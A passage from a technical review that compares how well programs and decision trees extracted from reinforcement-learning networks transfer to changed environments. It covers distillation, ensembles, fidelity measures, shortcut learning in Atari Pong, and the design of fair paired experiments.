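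### Short programs and families of grid worlds

The equivalence between networks and trees does not cover programs with loops, which have the strongest case for working on problems of any size. There is some theory about how short such programs can be. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, study square grid worlds divided into regions, each with its own set of permitted directions. The agent must travel from a starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible.

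Their programs consist of loops such as "from this edge, head for that edge, and repeat until you reach the goal". In one example, five regions force the agent to spiral in towards the target, and the program needs only four instructions inside one loop, however many times the agent goes round. They prove that whenever the target is reachable, some optimal program has a size at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of regions.

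This result shows that one policy language is enough for a whole family of grid worlds, but each grid world gets its own program. The spiral program contains the coordinates of the edges, so it would be wrong if the edges moved. The size bound assumes that each coordinate takes a fixed amount of space. When Shabadi and colleagues also count the digits in the coordinates, their bound on the space for each segment grows with the length of the path. They leave for future work the question of whether programs generalize better.

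Learning theory offers a general argument for short programs, the Occam bound. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any of them would solve many random training cases by luck. If a program that takes 100 bits to write down solves 1,000 randomly generated mazes, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most about 7% of further mazes from the same generator. For a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, the same calculation gives no useful limit, although the network may still do well on new mazes.

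But the bound holds only when the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, so it doesn't apply to mazes larger than any in training. We also can't find the program that scales by choosing the shortest one. In Karel's FourCorner task, the program that counts nine steps is about as short as the one that walks until it is blocked, but only the second works on larger grids.

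## Would another network transfer as well as the program?

Extraction changes more than the form of a policy, and Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the reported advantage of programs to these other changes. To check this, one could build a second network under the same conditions as the program and see whether it transfers too.

### Five changes at once

The table takes its examples from the 2018 racing program for the Aalborg track.

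| What changes | In the racing study | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Layers of weights become a short formula | Fit a formula and a small network to the same teacher, with the same data and inputs |
| Inputs | 29 sensors become two | Give a network only the program's two sensors |
| Designer's knowledge | The sketch allows only PID controllers and switches | Loosen the policy language, or give the network the PID terms as inputs |
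| Pressure for return | Laps take 159 seconds instead of 110 | Compare policies with the same lap time |
| Distillation | The program copies a finished network, partly on states from its own laps | Distil the teacher into a new network in the same way |

These categories overlap. The steering program is a weighted sum of three PID terms, so a network given those three numbers could compute the same output with one linear unit. If that network transferred and a network given raw sensor readings did not, the difference would be due to the three numbers, which come from control engineering, and a program would be just one way of using them.

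It is hard to make a network and a program optimize reward equally well. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that networks are more sensitive to the choice of reward because they tend to optimize it better than programs do. A researcher could stop a network's training early to match the program, but a half-trained network that laps the Aalborg track in 159 seconds may be slow because it weaves from side to side. Limiting a fully trained network's engine speed would give a cleaner match.

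The retests of racing and Karel changed the reward or the inputs, and the new networks transferred. Those networks were trained without a teacher, so the retests do not show how much distillation contributes.

### Distilling one network into another

Copying might help even when the student is also a network, because a student that learns from a finished teacher has a fixed target. During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the values a network has to fit keep shifting because they depend on its own changing behaviour. Earlier researchers found that such students sometimes do better than their teachers in new environments. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why and work out which data the student should learn from.

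Their theorem is easiest to follow with their own example, a robot arm with two joints that must bring its hand to a target. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on a circle around the target, 90° apart. In testing, it can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements solve the task. Suppose the teacher is optimal at the four training positions and possibly terrible everywhere else. The student is an ensemble, which here means N networks that each imitate the teacher from different initial weights and act by averaging their outputs. With high probability, the ensemble's return at the test positions falls short of the best possible return by at most

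K · (κA + B/√N).

- κ measures how far a test position can be from the nearest training position, as a straight-line distance on a circle of radius 1. It is 1.41 for two evenly spaced training positions, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight.
- A and B are constants that depend on the network architecture and the data. B also depends on how the initial weights vary and on the level of confidence required.
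- K is larger when rewards, movements or the student's actions respond more sharply to small changes.

Four times as many networks halve the second term, but only more varied training data reduce the first.

The second term exists because a network's output away from its training data depends partly on its random initial weights. The example network kept a random weight of 0.3 on the sensor that always read 0 in training. Ten students would keep ten different weights of about that size, some positive and some negative, so their average would typically be about 0.09. A reading of 4 would then add about 0.4 to the action instead of 1.2, and the system would settle near x = 0.6 instead of running out of control. Averaging gives networks part of the benefit that a program gets from ignoring the sensor.

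The proof assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that the dynamics are smooth enough for the effect of a small error to fade. It also bounds only the shortfall from the best possible return, so it doesn't prove that a student will beat its teacher.

Weltevrede and colleagues varied the number of networks and the number of training positions on the arm, using ordinary networks and 20 seeds. With four training positions, the test return was 0.78 for one network, 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. With one network, it was 0.39 for two training positions, 0.78 for four and 1.11 for eight. Going from four positions to eight helped more than adding 99 networks. The students could not have beaten their teacher here, because the teacher was a hand-written sequence of joint movements that should work from any shoulder position.

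The test against a trained teacher used Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for finding its way through doorways to a goal. The doorways, the goal and the agent's starting position and direction vary between layouts. The teacher trained on 200 layouts for 8 million steps. At the start of each training episode, a separate agent explored for up to 49 steps before the teacher took over, which gave the teacher more varied starting points.

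The students learned from one of three datasets:

- the teacher's ordinary episodes
- episodes in which the teacher took over after some wandering
- an equal mix of ordinary episodes and pure exploration

On 200 unseen layouts, students trained on either of the more varied datasets did better than those trained on the teacher's ordinary episodes. Ensembles of ten did better than single students with every dataset. The teacher averaged 0.92 in training and 0.74 on the unseen layouts, where the students' scores included 0.72 for a single network and 0.84 for an ensemble of ten. All three ensembles matched the teacher's 0.92 in training, so the difference was not visible in the training scores.

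The ensemble that learned from the episodes with wandering did significantly better than the teacher, and it needed only about 12% more steps in the environment than the teacher's training. But a single student that scores 0.72 is no better than its teacher, so copying does not always produce a gain. The mixed dataset worked badly when students copied the recorded actions instead of the teacher's choices, because about half of the recorded actions came from an explorer that ignored the goal.

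Four Rooms is a mild test because its unseen layouts are of the same kind as the training layouts, so they are not strictly off-distribution. Nobody has shown that a neural student would have finished the tracks on which the 2018 racing networks crashed. But NDPS trained its programs partly on states from their own laps, which probably made the data more varied than the teacher's laps alone. A program that beats its teacher should therefore also have to beat an ensemble of networks distilled from that teacher on equally varied data, because otherwise the gain could come from distillation alone.

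### One teacher, several kinds of student

Kohler and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a policy's form. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of student: a linear rule, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of tree with slanted splits, and four sizes of small network. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 students.

No form did best on every task. Small networks tended to do best on classic control tasks such as balancing a pole, while trees tended to do best on four Atari games, where the students received lists of object positions instead of screen images. The Atari result comes from only about 400 students, and it may have more to do with inputs than with form. Three of the four games supply at least 180 readings, and a tree uses only the readings it splits on, while a small network starts with a weight on every one.

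Kohler and colleagues scored all of these students on new episodes in their training environments, and report no off-distribution test. They cite earlier work for the idea that a simpler, more readable policy may generalize better, but do not test it. Running the same students with a longer pole or a heavier robot would provide much of the missing evidence without any new training.

In PROPEL's off-distribution comparison, programs finished twice as many unseen tracks as trees did. The comparison included no neural student, though, and Verma and colleagues wrote that even the programs' generalization left much room for improvement.

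In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both neural and symbolic students in new environments, but their teachers were not policies. Each teacher was a neural network that replaces part of a training algorithm, such as the rule that turns a gradient into a change in an agent's weights. Goldie and colleagues distilled these networks into new networks of the same size, networks with layers half as wide, and formulas. They then used each student to train agents in environments the teacher had not been trained in.

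| Teacher | Neural students in new environments | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-update penalty, 7 inputs | Often slightly better than the teacher | About the same as the neural students |
| Simple weight-update rule, 8 inputs | Mixed, and the smaller network could do worse | Struggled, and one produced invalid numbers |
| Complex weight-update rule, about 20 inputs | Small gain for one same-size student | Failed badly |

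With many inputs, the formula search tended to settle on nearly constant formulas. Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a learned algorithm into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, contrary to an earlier suggestion that symbolic functions should generalize better. They recommend distilling into a network of the same size instead, because it takes little compute and sometimes helps.

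This is a reason not to assume that formulas generalize better, but it is weaker evidence about policies. Goldie and colleagues trained each teacher only once. They also chose the neural students partly by their performance in the original environments, but the formulas only by how closely they matched the teacher. That difference could matter, since the traffic-light programs also did worse when selected for fidelity alone.

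### Can the form express the policy, and can training find it?

In the 2026 version of their paper, Rajabpour and colleagues propose that a form of policy allows transfer if it can represent a policy that transfers (expressivity) and the search can find that policy (discoverability). In their view, the policy languages in the best-known studies can represent much the same policies as networks can. The networks failed to transfer because training did not find the right policies, and changing the inputs or reward fixed this.

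Experiments can test claims about what a network can express. For example, a network without memory could never become reliable on Karel's StairClimber task from local readings alone, because cells that look alike require different actions. Giving the network the robot's last action as well removed that obstacle.

Discoverability is harder to test because, without further constraints, no result could refute it. If a network transfers, training found the right policy, and if it doesn't, one can always say that some other reward, architecture or set of inputs would have worked. The account becomes testable only when researchers fix the training method and budget in advance and predict how often a run will transfer.

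The word also covers two different problems. Counting only runs that master their training task as successes,

P(success) = P(masters training) × P(transfers, given that it mastered training).

A low first factor means that good policies are hard to reach, and a low second factor means that training reaches them but favors ones that don't transfer, or doesn't favor ones that do. In the parking retest, the state machines had a low first factor (2 of 30) and the networks had a low second factor (0 of 6). A stronger search should help with the first problem, but it may not help with the second, and may make it worse if the policy with the highest training return doesn't transfer.

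Carvalho and colleagues show that the search method matters even when the policy language stays the same, since hill climbing found good Karel programs that LEAPS missed. They also made a version of Karel with stricter rules about which moves are valid. Searching directly over programs worked better under those rules than searching the space LEAPS had learned from the original version. Neither experiment tested transfer to larger grids.

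The conjecture that better-optimized racing programs would stop transferring is a better test of the account because it is a riskier prediction. PROPEL's history with the hand-written controller partly supports this conjecture.

A further experiment could tell the two problems apart for networks. A researcher could train a network to imitate the racing program until the two drive alike on unseen tracks, then continue training the network for return on the original track. If the network still transferred afterwards, the main difficulty in 2018 was finding such a policy. If it got faster on the original track but began to crash on others, the reward favours policies that don't transfer, and a better search would not help.

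### A language that makes the right policy easy to find

Defenders of programs can accept all of this and still claim an advantage. Even if a network can represent the right policy, training may seldom find it, whereas a good policy language rules out most of the bad policies before the search begins. Rajabpour and colleagues themselves suggested in 2025 that adding a ready-made test for "close to an object" to the parking language might let the search succeed with less data.

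The repaired networks needed human help too. Someone had to decide to give a Karel network only the neighbouring cells and its last action as input. The idea of limiting its view to neighbouring cells came straight from the policy language. Someone also had to realize that speed was the problem in the racing task. Such repairs are easier to find after seeing a program that works, so the retests make the networks look easier to fix than they would have been in 2018.

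This is a good practical argument for programs, but it doesn't show that the program form is responsible for the transfer. An engineer can build useful knowledge such as "look only at the neighbouring cells" into either a policy language or a network's inputs. The program has an advantage of its own only when the knowledge is hard to supply to a network, which may be true of an instruction to repeat a manoeuvre until some condition holds.

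A language can also result in programs that generalize poorly. The racing sketch led to programs that ignore the road ahead, and Karel's language makes counting steps as easy to express as walking until blocked. If designers choose a language after seeing the test tasks, they may have built the answer into it.

### A fair paired test

The following design uses the racing task, but would work for most of the others.

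1. Before any testing, fix the policy language, the reward and the list of test tracks. Someone who has not worked on the language should choose the tracks.
2. Train at least 30 networks on the same track with different seeds. Each one is a teacher.
3. From each teacher, extract a program and distil a small network. Both students get the same inputs, including the PID terms, and the same number of laps and queries to the teacher. Each learns from its own laps as well as the teacher's, and the same rule selects the final version.
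4. From each teacher, also distil an ensemble of ten networks that read all 29 sensors. This is a cheap neural alternative that needs no knowledge of which sensors matter.
5. Limit the engine speed of every policy to several different levels, and compare policies that have the same lap time on the training track.
6. Run every policy on every test track, including policies that failed on the training track.

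Comparing the program with the small network tests the combined effect of the program's form and the search that form requires. Comparing the small network with the ensemble tests the combined effect of restricting the inputs and using one network instead of ten. The program's form should be credited with the transfer only if the program beats both the small network and the ensemble. Repeating step 3 with a looser policy language would show how much the result depends on the sketch.

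The analysis should compare each program with the small network from the same teacher. Suppose that on one test track, the two have the same outcome in 18 of 30 pairs. Only the other 12 pairs help show which form transfers better. If form made no difference, those 12 would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time, and 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time. With three pairs, even a 3–0 split would occur a quarter of the time.

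For each test track, the results should include the share of all 30 teachers whose students finished it. They should also include the share that finished among students that had first mastered the training track, along with the number that failed to master it.

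## When does the extracted policy fail where its network succeeded?

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a network that played a toy version of Pong. Both earned a perfect score, but a solver found a starting position from which the tree can lose and the network does not. Most documented failures of this kind happen in the training environment, so they reflect poor imitation of the network rather than poor transfer to new conditions. Their causes still matter off-distribution, where an extracted policy is more likely to reach a state it handles badly.

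### A ball near the edge of the screen

In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long has to stop it from leaving through the bottom. The network kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 time steps in all 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly.

A policy can play 50 perfect games and still have a weakness, since one that loses 5% of its games would win 50 in a row about one time in 13.

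Bastani and colleagues turned the game into a logic problem to cover every start. They considered all starts in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen and falling at a vertical speed between 1 and 2. Such a ball needs at most 40 steps to go down the screen and back up. If every such start leads to the ball moving upwards again by step 40, the ball will return to the upper half and the same argument applies to its next fall, so the tree never loses.

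The physics and the tree are both piecewise linear, so each region of states has its own linear formula for the next state. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write 40 steps of play as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They added the condition that the ball does not come back up, then used the standard solver Z3 to search for a starting state that satisfied all the constraints. Any solution would be a losing game, and if none existed, the tree could not lose.

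Z3 found a case in which the extracted policy can fail. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The network handled this start, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether the network fails from other starting positions.

Studying the losing game led to two repairs. One adds a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in a region of states where the tree's action was clearly wrong. The other leaves the tree unchanged and makes the paddle one unit longer, which makes the game easier but doesn't improve the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

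### States missing from the student's data

An extracted policy can fail because it reaches states missing from its training data. This is why, when NDPS learned only from the network's own laps in the 2018 racing study, it found no program that could finish either training track.

In a team, an agent's partners can also lead it into unfamiliar states. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extracts trees for a game in which two defenders guard two targets from an adversary. Only one target is real, and the adversary does not know which. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once. One extraction method, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each defender while the other defender is still a network. The other, MAVIPER, grows the trees together and collects data from games in which the teammates are trees too.

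The network defenders succeeded in 90% of games against the adversary they had trained with, while the MAVIPER trees succeeded in 76% and the IVIPER trees in 32% against the same adversary. Each IVIPER tree learned alongside a skilled network but then had to play with another tree, which makes different mistakes.

Missing data may be only part of the explanation. Both IVIPER trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, whereas each MAVIPER tree focused on a different target. MAVIPER also did worse when Milani and colleagues removed either its predictions of the partner's actions or its new rule for weighting states.

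The usual way to fill in missing data is to query the teacher in the states the student reaches, but this works only where the teacher acts well. In a small navigation task, *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that a network's guidance was reliable near its own path and became noisier farther away.

### Too few leaves

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares ten trees of at most 1,024 leaves each to their teachers. Most pairs earned similar returns. The table gives average returns for five pairs, including the three with the largest differences.

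| Task | Tree | Network (teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 236 | 262 |
| LunarLander, standard | 233 | 149 |

The trees earned 56% of their teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. The study tentatively attributes these losses to the limit on leaves. An earlier result fits this explanation. Bastani and colleagues extracted a half-cheetah tree with 9,757 nodes, or about 4,900 leaves, that earned a return of 4,014, compared with its teacher's 4,189. However, that teacher earned less than half as much as the one in the table, so it may have been easier to copy.

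Missing data could also have contributed. The study describes fitting each tree to actions recorded from its teacher, and a good walking network rarely stumbles, so the recordings would contain few examples of recovery. The Walker2d tree's returns varied much more between episodes than its teacher's (a standard deviation of 1,061 against 401), which is consistent with the tree sometimes falling. Fitting a 5,000-leaf tree to the same data would help separate the two causes.

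On the standard LunarLander task, the tree did much better than its teacher. The study suggests that the teacher may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. But both policies ran in the environment where the teacher trained, so the result is not evidence of transfer. It also comes from a single network, and the teacher did better than the tree when thrust was continuous.

Programs can lose capacity too. Some methods train a program in a blended form, with several branches partly active at once, and then convert it to an ordinary program. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) point out in *DiPRL* that this conversion can discard branches and parameters that training had optimized, which lowers the return. The loss is similar to the one in extraction, although these methods do not copy a network.

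### Rare states that decide the outcome

The main algorithm in the pruning study removes the nodes that a tree uses least. After each round of cuts, it reruns the policy and undoes any cuts that lower the return too much, because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. On LunarLander with continuous thrust, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 116 lowered the average return from 237 to 138, yet a tree pruned further, to 32 leaves, averaged 206. Returns varied widely between episodes, so these figures are rough, but performance seems to depend on which tests a tree keeps as well as how many.

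Bastani and colleagues justify VIPER's weighting with an invented corridor, an extreme case in which a student that misses only the turn towards the reward gets no reward. Giving extra weight to states like that turn lets a tree be much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger, which treats all disagreements with the network equally, needed 7,967. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) also extracts trees by maximizing reward instead of accuracy.

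This approach can hurt performance off-distribution, because a state that hardly matters in the training environment may be decisive elsewhere. For example, a small tree's poor steering near the edge does little harm on a track with wide verges but would end the race on a track lined with walls.

### Information that the student lacks

An extracted policy may receive less information than the network it came from. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, teams of drones search a grid for three targets. Each drone's network uses 14 readings of its own and messages from nearby drones. Trees that received only the 14 readings chose the network's action 78.2% of the time. Trees with the same depth limit that could choose from 50 designed features, including distances to targets and the messages received, chose it 97.9% of the time.

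Even these better trees did slightly worse as a team than the networks, capturing all three targets within the time limit in 43.8% of episodes, against 48.2%. The trees' figure comes from a probabilistic model of their behaviour, and the networks' from simulated episodes. About 68% of the remaining disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred in crowded areas, where communication is most complex, and only 7% occurred close to another drone. That low share near other drones may be why the chance of a collision hardly differed, at 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks.

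No one could have predicted this from the overall fidelity figure. The study's general bound adds the 2.1% disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps, which gives an upper limit of about 4.2 on the networks' collision probability. This is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. The collision results also cover only drones that start in random positions, not those that start in a cluster or next to the boundary.

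Lack of memory can be a more serious problem. A tree can exactly represent any policy that depends only on the current state, as *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) notes, but a recurrent network may also use earlier observations. *The act of remembering* (2020) cites a 1994 proof that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with it. The Karel trees that scored 0.02 on StairClimber, where many cells look alike, had no memory.

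An extracted policy can also ignore information and still perform well until conditions change. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) describes a task in which an agent can probe a hidden condition before acting. A policy that ignored the probe's result earned a high return while one condition was much more common than the other, but did badly when the odds were reversed. A policy that used the result did well in both cases. Neither policy was a tree extracted from a network, but a small tree that gives each leaf its most common action could also ignore the probe's result.

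Distillation can also make neural students generalize worse. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trained some camera-based robot policies directly by reinforcement learning and others by using DAgger to copy a teacher with privileged information. The two groups did about equally well in training conditions, but the copies got worse much faster outside them. Both groups were networks with matching architectures, so a student can transfer badly for reasons unrelated to being a tree or a program. However, the study does not test the copies against their teachers.

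### Failures the student inherits

When a network fails, a policy extracted by copying it will probably fail too. In their 2019 racing study, Verma and colleagues extracted NDPS programs and VIPER trees from DDPG networks and ran them on the tracks where the networks had trained. The table shows the share of 25 seeds that ended in a crash.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
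|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG networks | 24% | 28% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| NDPS programs | 24% | 28% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| VIPER trees | 24% | 28% | 40% | 68% | 92% |

The simplest explanation is that the students of the 63 networks that crashed also crashed, and the students of the 62 that finished also finished. That match would be so exact that the researchers may have counted a student as crashed whenever its teacher had never learned the track.

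There is no sign that extraction added crashes on the training tracks, but it did make the programs slower than the networks. The median lap of Aalborg took 163 seconds for the NDPS programs and 101 seconds for the networks. PROPEL's programs, which started from a hand-written controller instead of a network, crashed in only 4% to 16% of runs.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Milani and colleagues also tested their defenders against adversaries that the networks had not trained with. New adversaries change how the environment responds to the defenders' actions. The table shows how often the defenders covered both targets. The trees had a maximum depth of four.

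| Adversary | Network defenders | MAVIPER trees | IVIPER trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (familiar) | 90% | 76% | 32% |
| MAVIPER tree | 93% | 76% | 33% |
| IVIPER tree | 92% | 78% | 32% |
| Tree from behaviour cloning | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| Tree trained without a teacher | 79% | 77% | 33% |

The trees did worse than the networks against every adversary, but not because the adversaries were unfamiliar. The MAVIPER trees were 14 points behind against the familiar adversary and an average of 11.5 points behind against the others. Three of the unfamiliar adversaries were copies of the familiar one, so they may have behaved much like it. The trees were only two points behind against the adversary trained without a teacher, which was probably the least familiar.

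Trees do worse in the adversary role. Against the network defenders, the network adversary reached the real target in 62% of games and the MAVIPER tree adversary in 40%. Against the weaker IVIPER defenders, which neither adversary had trained with, those rates rose to 77% and 45%, widening the gap from 22 points to 32. Milani and colleagues suggest that the trees may be too simple to capture important details of how the defenders behave.

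In this game, the network transferred better than the tree extracted from it, though on a small scale. Milani and colleagues trained one set of networks and repeated the extraction ten times, so another set of networks might give a different result.

### How 99% agreement can mislead

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, extracted formulas from small networks that control simulated grass-eating animals on a grid. These networks came from evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Each takes as input 11 numbers between 0 and 1, which describe the grass nearby, other animals in four directions, and the animal's energy and age. Its output determines whether the animal makes one of four moves or stays put.

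One formula agreed with its network on 509 of 512 test inputs. It compares the animal's age with the grass readings to the left, above and to the right. The animal moves toward the largest grass reading, unless its age is larger than all three, in which case it moves down.

Wang and colleagues drew all 11 numbers in each test input uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An animal's real inputs are quite different. With at most 75 animals on a 68 × 68 grid, an animal probably often has no others in sight, and its four readings for other animals should then all be 0. On average, only one random input in 10,000 has all four below 0.1, so the 512 test inputs very probably included none like this. The formula may still match the network in such states, but the 99% figure doesn't show that it does. Wang and colleagues used formulas to retrain the networks but did not put a formula directly in control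 of an animal, so it is unclear how well an animal controlled by one would survive.

Low fidelity can be misleading too, because an extracted policy that often chooses different actions from its network may still perform better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections. From it they extracted a single 100-leaf tree and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%. Yet each kept the grid running through 59 of 100 held-out three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

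One likely reason is that the network was only partly trained and chose its actions with some randomness, whereas the students always take the same action in the same state. Letting the network always take its preferred action would test this, but Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report such a test. The held-out episodes had new patterns of supply and demand on the same grid, so they were still in-distribution.

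The tree could still do worse than the network if conditions changed more. The network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on connections may generalize poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. The tree would then have learned a shortcut, and measuring its fidelity to the network on familiar states would not reveal the problem.

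For transfer, the inputs that matter are those a good policy would meet in the new environment. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student's return can be bounded by how closely its actions match the best policy's in the states that policy visits. Matching the teacher in those states helps only if the teacher acts well there. Anyone who can collect inputs from the new environment can usually run both policies there too, and comparing their returns tests transfer more directly than measuring fidelity does.

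## What do these differences reveal about the network?

A paired test under changed conditions has four possible outcomes. Each gives some evidence about how the teacher network works, but none is conclusive, because a student can match its teacher's actions in training while relying on different information.

| Outcome | What it suggests about the network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | Whatever the network relies on survived the change | Whether the student relies on the same thing |
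| Both fail | The student may have copied a fault | Whether they fail for the same reason, and whether any policy could succeed |
| Only the network fails | The network may depend on something the student left out | Whether that dependence caused the failure |
| Only the student fails | The network may have information or precision that the student lacks | Whether the student just had too little data |

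A network and the program extracted from it can both pass a test even if they work very differently. Suppose a network plays Pong using the position of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, while the extracted program uses the position of the ball itself. If the test only speeds up the ball a little, the paddle still follows it and both policies may win. The test can reveal the difference only if the paddle stops following the ball.

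### A shortcut in Pong

This example is close to a real case from the Atari version of Pong. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the difference in points runs from −21 to 21. Trained networks usually beat the built-in opponent easily. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the networks can win by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but not in situations unlike those in training.

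The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random policy play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. A policy that lines up its own paddle with the opponent's will therefore usually be about level with the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues trained small networks on object positions and on relations between objects, such as distances, then used VIPER to extract decision trees. The Pong tree revealed a shortcut, basing its choice of action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

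If the tree describes the network accurately, the network should play very badly when the opponent is hidden. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and ran the policies without retraining them. The trees dropped to the level of random play, and so did networks that play from screen images. The trees were not extracted from those image-based networks, so this was not a paired comparison, but the tree had revealed a weakness that those networks shared.

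A network might also fail this test just because a screen with one paddle looks strange. A better test keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball, until the other player has hit the ball back. This should hardly affect a policy that tracks the ball. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) ran this test on networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Networks trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so it is no harder to learn, and human players scored about equally badly on both versions (−13.7 and −12.2).

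*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with image-based networks from six training methods. Its scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Training method | Original Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
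| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six methods produced networks whose scores fell sharply, but the scores of IMPALA's networks fell only a few points, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap. So networks trained on this game don't always learn the shortcut. It is unclear why IMPALA's networks avoided it.

A score of −15 is also better than random play, which averaged about −20. The failing networks may make some use of the ball's position, or the frozen paddle may still be a rough guide when the ball flies straight across the screen.

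### What importance maps can miss

An importance map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for networks trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player, so it was reasonable to think the networks played sensibly until the tree revealed the shortcut. A network that uses the opponent's position to aim past it can produce the same map as one that uses that position to find the ball.

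Saliency maps are better at revealing a shortcut when it has its own place on the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) added a few pixels encoding an expert's preferred action to the top of each frame. They trained some networks with these hints and others with random values in the same pixels. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which networks relied on the hints.

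Thirty-one students also watched videos of one network from each group playing Breakout. The share who correctly picked the network without hints as the more robust one rose from 35% without maps to 58% with them. Maps are therefore useful for catching a network that focuses on the wrong part of the screen, but they would be less useful in Pong, where the opponent's paddle is a reasonable place to focus.

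### Repairing the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, trained a new network and extracted a new tree. The new tree could play with the opponent hidden. In the original game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the tree that could read the opponent's position. Relying on the opponent had brought no measurable benefit, so this shortcut could not have been detected from the training score. Adding a small reward for staying level with the ball also produced policies that did not rely on the opponent.

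Editing the student directly is even easier. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents a Pong program, extracted from a network, that uses the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. The researchers replaced it with the ball's vertical position. Without retraining, the edited program played the original game as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent froze.

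This confirms that the program relied on the opponent in that one test. But the edit doesn't change the network, so it doesn't prove that the network relied on the opponent in the same way.

A second edit in the same study fixed a failure caused by the reward rather than by a shortcut. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for each diver collected. Neither the network nor its program brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver, and the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

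### Simplified Atari games

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in 17 Atari games, using 32 altered versions. Most were meant to be easier than the original or to differ only in appearance. In an accompanying study, people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one altered version. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, slightly lower in one, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

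The networks mostly got worse, sometimes after tiny changes. Colouring the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut the PPO networks' score from 391 to 4. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the side cut the DQN networks' score from 4,173 to 475.

Symbolic policies also got worse, but by less. Blüml and colleagues tested decision trees of the kind that exposed the Pong shortcut, and these had the smallest overall drop of any group, about 20%. On 9 of the 15 games in the human study, the trees lost less than 30% of their performance. Colour changes hardly affected any of the policies that read lists of objects, including the neural networks, because an object's position doesn't depend on its colour. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in all of these policies.

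The trees take objects as input while most of the networks take pixels, so these are not paired comparisons. A network that takes objects as input also resists colour changes, so that resistance comes from the inputs.

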